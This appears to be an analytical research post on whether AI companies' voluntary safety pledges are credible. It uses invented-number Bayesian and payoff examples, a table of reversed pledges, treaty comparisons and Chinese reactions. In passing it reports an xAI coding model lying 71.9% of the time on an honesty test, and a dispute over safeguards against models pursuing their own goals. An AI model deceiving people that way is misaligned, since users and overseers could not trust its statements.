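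Some signals are also easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, a 2023 paper on how developers can show good intentions, examines how difficult it is to send a signal "without performing the associated action". OpenAI could very easily promise its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power without providing it, because outsiders could not see how much the team received.

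### A worked example

Suppose there are two types of company. A steadfast company keeps a pledge under pressure with probability 0.8, and an opportunist does so with probability 0.2. A rival cannot tell which type a company is and thinks each equally likely. These numbers are invented to illustrate the inference.

In a hypothetical group of 100 such companies, 50 are steadfast and 50 are opportunists, and all are under pressure to drop a pledge. Of the steadfast companies, 40 keep the pledge and 10 reverse it. Of the opportunists, 10 keep it and 40 reverse it. Only 10 of the 50 companies that reversed are steadfast, so a rival that sees a reversal should lower its estimated probability that the company is steadfast from 0.5 to 0.2. If the rival sees the company keep the pledge, it should raise that probability to 0.8.

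To predict whether the next pledge will hold under pressure, the rival has to allow for both types. After a reversal, the chance that it holds is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32.

| What the rival has seen | Belief that the company is steadfast | Chance that its next pledge holds under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| It kept a pledge under pressure | 0.8 | 0.68 |
| Nobody has tested its pledge | 0.5 | 0.5 |
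| It reversed a pledge under pressure | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The rival's belief stays at 0.5 however long an untested pledge has stood. A pledge's age counts in a company's favour only if the pledge was difficult to keep for some of that time.

How much a rival can infer also depends on how hard the pledge was to keep. Suppose the pressure is so strong that steadfast companies keep their pledges only 30% of the time, and opportunists 5%. A reversal then lowers the rival's belief that the company is steadfast only to 0.42, because most companies of either type would have reversed. Keeping the pledge raises it to 0.86. Anthropic's pause commitment might have delayed the company by years, so dropping the commitment is weaker evidence about its character than dropping an easy promise would have been.

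Patell and Guest raise two problems with this kind of inference. One is that a party's type can change, either because new people take charge or because the same people come to want different things. If a quarter of companies switched type before the next test, a pledge would have a 0.41 chance of holding after a reversal and a 0.59 chance after a kept pledge. Past behavior would still be informative, but less so than if types were fixed. At OpenAI, two senior people behind the Superalignment promise left within a year of making it.

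The other problem is that a country's conduct today may be a poor guide to what it would do if AI made it far stronger than everyone else, because the penalties that restrain it now might then seem trivial. The same could be true of a company. Anthropic gave up a contract worth at most $200 million, and risked much more, to keep its limits on military use. A rival cannot infer from this that Anthropic would keep a promise if breaking it would secure a lasting lead over the whole industry.

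### Whether the rival should hold back

The rival also needs to know what it would gain or lose by trusting the company. The table gives the rival's payoff in each case, again with invented numbers.

| | Company keeps its pledge | Company reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Rival holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Rival races | 2 | 1 |

If the pledge holds with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average. Racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half.

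By this test, the rival should race after a reversal, since racing is worth 1.32 and holding back is worth 0.96. After a kept pledge, it should hold back, since that is worth 2.04 and racing is worth 1.68. If the pledge is untested, the two choices are worth the same.

The example assumes that the rival would rather both sides held back than win the race, which may not be true of every rival. If racing against a restrained company were worth 4 instead of 2, racing would always be better, and the rival would not slow down even if the pledge were certain to hold.

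### Why notice can matter more than trust

Holding back alone is worth 0 in the table because the rival discovers the reversal too late to respond. If the rival learned of the reversal early enough to restart its own work, holding back alone might be worth 0.8, nearly as much as if both had raced from the start. The rival should then hold back whenever *p* is above one sixth.

This changes the rival's decision after a reversal. The next pledge still has only a 0.32 chance of holding, but holding back is now worth 1.50 and racing is worth 1.32. The rival could hold back even if it knew the company was an opportunist, whose pledges hold one time in five.

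Rebuilding trust takes much longer than giving notice, which a company could start doing with its next revision. In the example, a company that has reversed one pledge must keep a second under pressure to return to even odds, and a third before holding back is clearly better for the rival. Such tests may be years apart. Imperfect notice can also be enough, because after one reversal it only has to raise the rival's payoff from holding back alone to about 0.53.

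Giving notice also makes reversal less tempting, because the company gains less of a head start if its rival can respond sooner. A rival that expects early notice does not need to believe the pledge will last for ever. Patell and Guest make a similar point about states, whose adversaries may need reassurance only until the strategic situation changes.

A promise to give notice is itself a pledge, so a company could delete it along with the rule it protects unless a contract or law makes the promise binding. Notice of a change in wording also doesn't help if a company lets a pledge lapse without changing its wording.

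### How long the pledges lasted

The table shows how long the main reversed pledges lasted. Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* dates Google's promise to June 2018. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) reported in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the promise was still on the company's website on 30 January 2025, five days before Google removed it.

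The shortest-lived pledge appears in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

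| Pledge | In force | Lifetime | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google on weapons and surveillance | June 2018 to February 2025 | About 6 years 8 months | None |
| Anthropic's pause commitment | September 2023 to February 2026 | About 2 years 5 months | None before the new text took effect, though no model had yet triggered a pause |
| OpenAI's ban on military use | 2023 to January 2024 | Probably under 11 months | None, and the changelog left it out |
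| OpenAI's fifth of its computing power | July 2023 until the team closed in May 2024 | About 10 months, apparently without ever being met | None |
| xAI's honesty threshold | August 2025 | About a week, unless coding models were exempt | None |

The companies gave no advance notice in any of these five cases, though companies can give it when they want to. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave their customers at least 30 days' notice of new usage policies.

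The average of these lifetimes is an unreliable estimate of how long the next pledge will last. The table leaves out pledges still in force, such as Anthropic's limits on military use, because their final lifetimes are not known yet, and some may last for decades.

### How states leave treaties

Treaties often set out how a party may withdraw. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted the missile defences of the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed a party to leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to give six months' notice and explain what those events were. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left in June 2002. The next day, Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a separate treaty on nuclear weapons.

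Because the ABM Treaty required notice, Russia knew the date of the US withdrawal six months ahead and could plan its response. A company reading Anthropic's version 3.0, by contrast, learned of the change on the day it took effect. The notice clause did not prevent the withdrawal, and the requirement to give a reason hardly constrained the United States, which was the judge of its own interests.

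Six months' notice also gave rivals more time to respond in missile defence than it would in AI. The United States did not install the first interceptors of its new system in Alaska until 2004, and rivals could watch the construction by satellite. An AI company can release a model within days of changing its policy if the model is already trained. To give a rival comparable warning, it might have to announce the change before training begins.

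Even a treaty's notice period can fail to give much warning. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving after all, and claimed that only one day of notice remained.

### What the reversed pledges cannot show

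These cases are a biased sample of company pledges because they attracted attention by failing. Suppose 100 pledges come under pressure and half of them hold. If reporters cover 45 of the 50 reversals but only 10 of the 50 kept pledges, a reader will see 10 kept pledges among 55 cases and conclude that 18% of pledges hold, rather than 50%.

The Midas Project's tracker is designed to record changes to safety policies and violations of them, so it is a good place to find failures but can't be used to calculate the failure rate. Gallagher's conclusion that a system of self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules" may be right, but four companies' failures cannot establish it without a count of the rules those companies kept.

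The table also has only five cases, and two are from OpenAI, so one management team's habits could explain both of those. The pledges differ too much to pool with confidence, since a refusal to build weapons, a share of computing power and a test score create different temptations and are not equally easy to check.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a company has reversed a pledge. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous, and that it meant to require those safeguards only if a model could also act alone for long periods. Two outside commentators did not find the wording ambiguous. A rival that thought a breach as likely as not should lower its probability that the company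 is steadfast from 0.5 to about 0.35, rather than to the 0.2 that would follow from a certain breach.

### Whether pledges deserve any weight

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that RSPs would "easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", in a passage that Gallagher quotes. They argued that training a leading model costs so much that only large technology companies and a few big investors can pay for it, and that these backers will not risk billions on a developer that might decline to release the model. They concluded that, whatever its founders believe, a developer that puts safety before profit loses its funding and falls behind.

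They pointed to the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023, when OpenAI nearly lost most of its staff and computing power to Microsoft within hours. They also noted that Meta had published no safety framework at the time and did not seem to have suffered for it. Nineteen months after they wrote, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, citing competition as one reason. They deserve credit for the prediction, because many people who knew the company well expected the opposite.

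The argument does not show that pledges deserve no weight. If they deserved none, a company with a pledge would be no more likely to hold back than a company without one. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 are evidence against that, since its written rule made it act while it was still unsure of the danger. Its refusal of the Pentagon's demand is harder to fit into the theory, because the refusal threatened a large part of its business but investors went on to fund it generously.

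Breaking a promise can also hurt a company, for example by exposing it to claims that it misled investors. Hermle and Leicht's theory is more useful for predicting when a pledge will fail. A rival that accepts the theory should watch the pledge's annual cost to the company and expect trouble when that cost rises, but it need not ignore the pledge before then.

### Open revision as honest updating

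On a more charitable view, a company that openly revises a pledge is only admitting what it has learned. Williams and Freund took roughly this view of Anthropic's rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi agreed that announcing the change early showed more integrity than silently breaking the policy later. He still held that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on, and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another.

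How a company reverses a pledge is also evidence of whether it is steadfast. Suppose that, in the worked example, steadfast companies that reverse a pledge do so openly 90% of the time and opportunists only half the time. After an open reversal, a rival should put the probability that the company is steadfast at 0.31, compared with 0.2 if it knew only that the company had reversed the pledge. After a quiet reversal, the probability falls to 0.05. On these numbers, a rival should have lost more confidence in OpenAI over its unannounced deletion than in Anthropic over its published rewrite.

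If a company revises a promise only in response to evidence, some revisions should make that promise stricter. Anthropic has tightened several of its rules, including those on weapons software and outside review. But it has only weakened its promise to pause, in 2024 and again in 2026. OpenAI has loosened its rules on working with the armed forces twice since 2023.

A rival can use this pattern to predict the direction of future changes without knowing the motive. The pattern does not prove bad faith, because every company may have learned the same unwelcome facts, such as how slowly governments would act. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause. According to thezvi, the market's probability was about zero by April 2026.

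If a company sincerely concludes that its promise was a mistake, a rival that has already held back is just as exposed as if the company had been lying. Openness helps the rival mainly by giving it more time to respond, as Anthropic's early rewrite did to some extent.

### Pledges that depend on reciprocity

Perhaps companies keep their pledges only while their competitors do the same. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) had suggested that early voluntary commitments should include "escape clauses" in case a developer outside the arrangement was close to building a more capable model. After Anthropic's rewrite, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher recounts.

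If this reading is right, the rival's own decision affects the chance that the pledge holds. Suppose the company keeps its promise with probability 0.7 if the rival holds back, but only 0.1 if the rival races. Holding back is then worth 2.1 to the rival, and racing only 1.1. If the 0.1 stays fixed, holding back is the better choice as long as the probability that the company would reciprocate is at least 0.37, down from the original threshold of 0.5.

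A pledge that depends on a rival's restraint works only if the company can see that restraint, and a third developer can still undermine it by not holding back. If a pledge depends on four other developers all holding back, and each does so independently with probability 0.8, the chance that all four do is 41%.

The record supports this reading for promises to pause, but much less for other pledges. OpenAI deleted its military ban because it wanted to do defence work, and did not cite competitors' conduct as a reason. Anthropic kept its military limits even as OpenAI signed with the Pentagon. In 2026 OpenAI paused training without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A company seems more likely to demand reciprocity when restraint could let competitors overtake it. The wishes of large customers may matter more than competitors' progress when a pledge limits what customers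 may do.

### Reactions in China

A Chinese reader might see an American company's reversal as a sign of what the American government intends. Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts responding to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power.

The response to Google's reversal fits this pattern. Junzhengping Studio, a social media account of the People's Liberation Army, published a short commentary the day after Google removed its weapons pledge. The studio warned that a company with Google's data and technology "could pose immeasurable risks to the world" and told "relevant parties in the United States" not to open Pandora's box, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Google's Removal of the "AI Weapons Ban" Is an Extremely Dangerous Signal*. MLex's *China's military warns of risks following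 Google's AI policy shift* (2025) also reported the warning. The studio treated the change as alarming news but did not claim that China had held anything back because of the pledge.

Chinese commentators said more about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company kept its promise. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* found little sympathy for a company that had banned Chinese-controlled customers and had just accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its models. The business publication TMTPost predicted that power would crush idealists like Anthropic. A column in the news outlet Guancha was more generous, saying that the company feared unconstrained AI in anyone's hands and drew "red lines in both directions".

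According to ChinaTalk, many Chinese observers thought China had long since settled the matter by never letting companies set limits on military use, and they doubted that an American company could hold out against its government. This doubt matters to a rival government even if it trusts the company. In the worked example, a company that has kept a pledge under pressure has a 0.68 probability of keeping the next. A 30% chance that its government would force it to give way lowers that probability to 0.48, just below the minimum at which the rival should hold back.

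Chinese officials have directed their objections at Washington. TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) reported that Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, was responding to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted access to American companies' AI. In the bilingual text in Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he called for people to remain in charge of military AI and for the United Nations to lead its governance. He also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek what the Chinese version calls "absolute military hegemony".

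Pei-Shiue Hsieh of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research feared that company pledges would restrain only democracies. In a passage that ChinaTalk translated, he compared them to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which limited American missiles while China, not a party to it, built up its own.

All this is thin evidence about whether Beijing relies on company pledges. It includes only one direct response to a reversal, and none of the statements is from a Chinese AI developer that might have slowed down because an American one had promised to. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, whose views appear in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wanted governments to agree on international red lines for military AI and to improve communication between the major powers, but did not propose relying on the companies.
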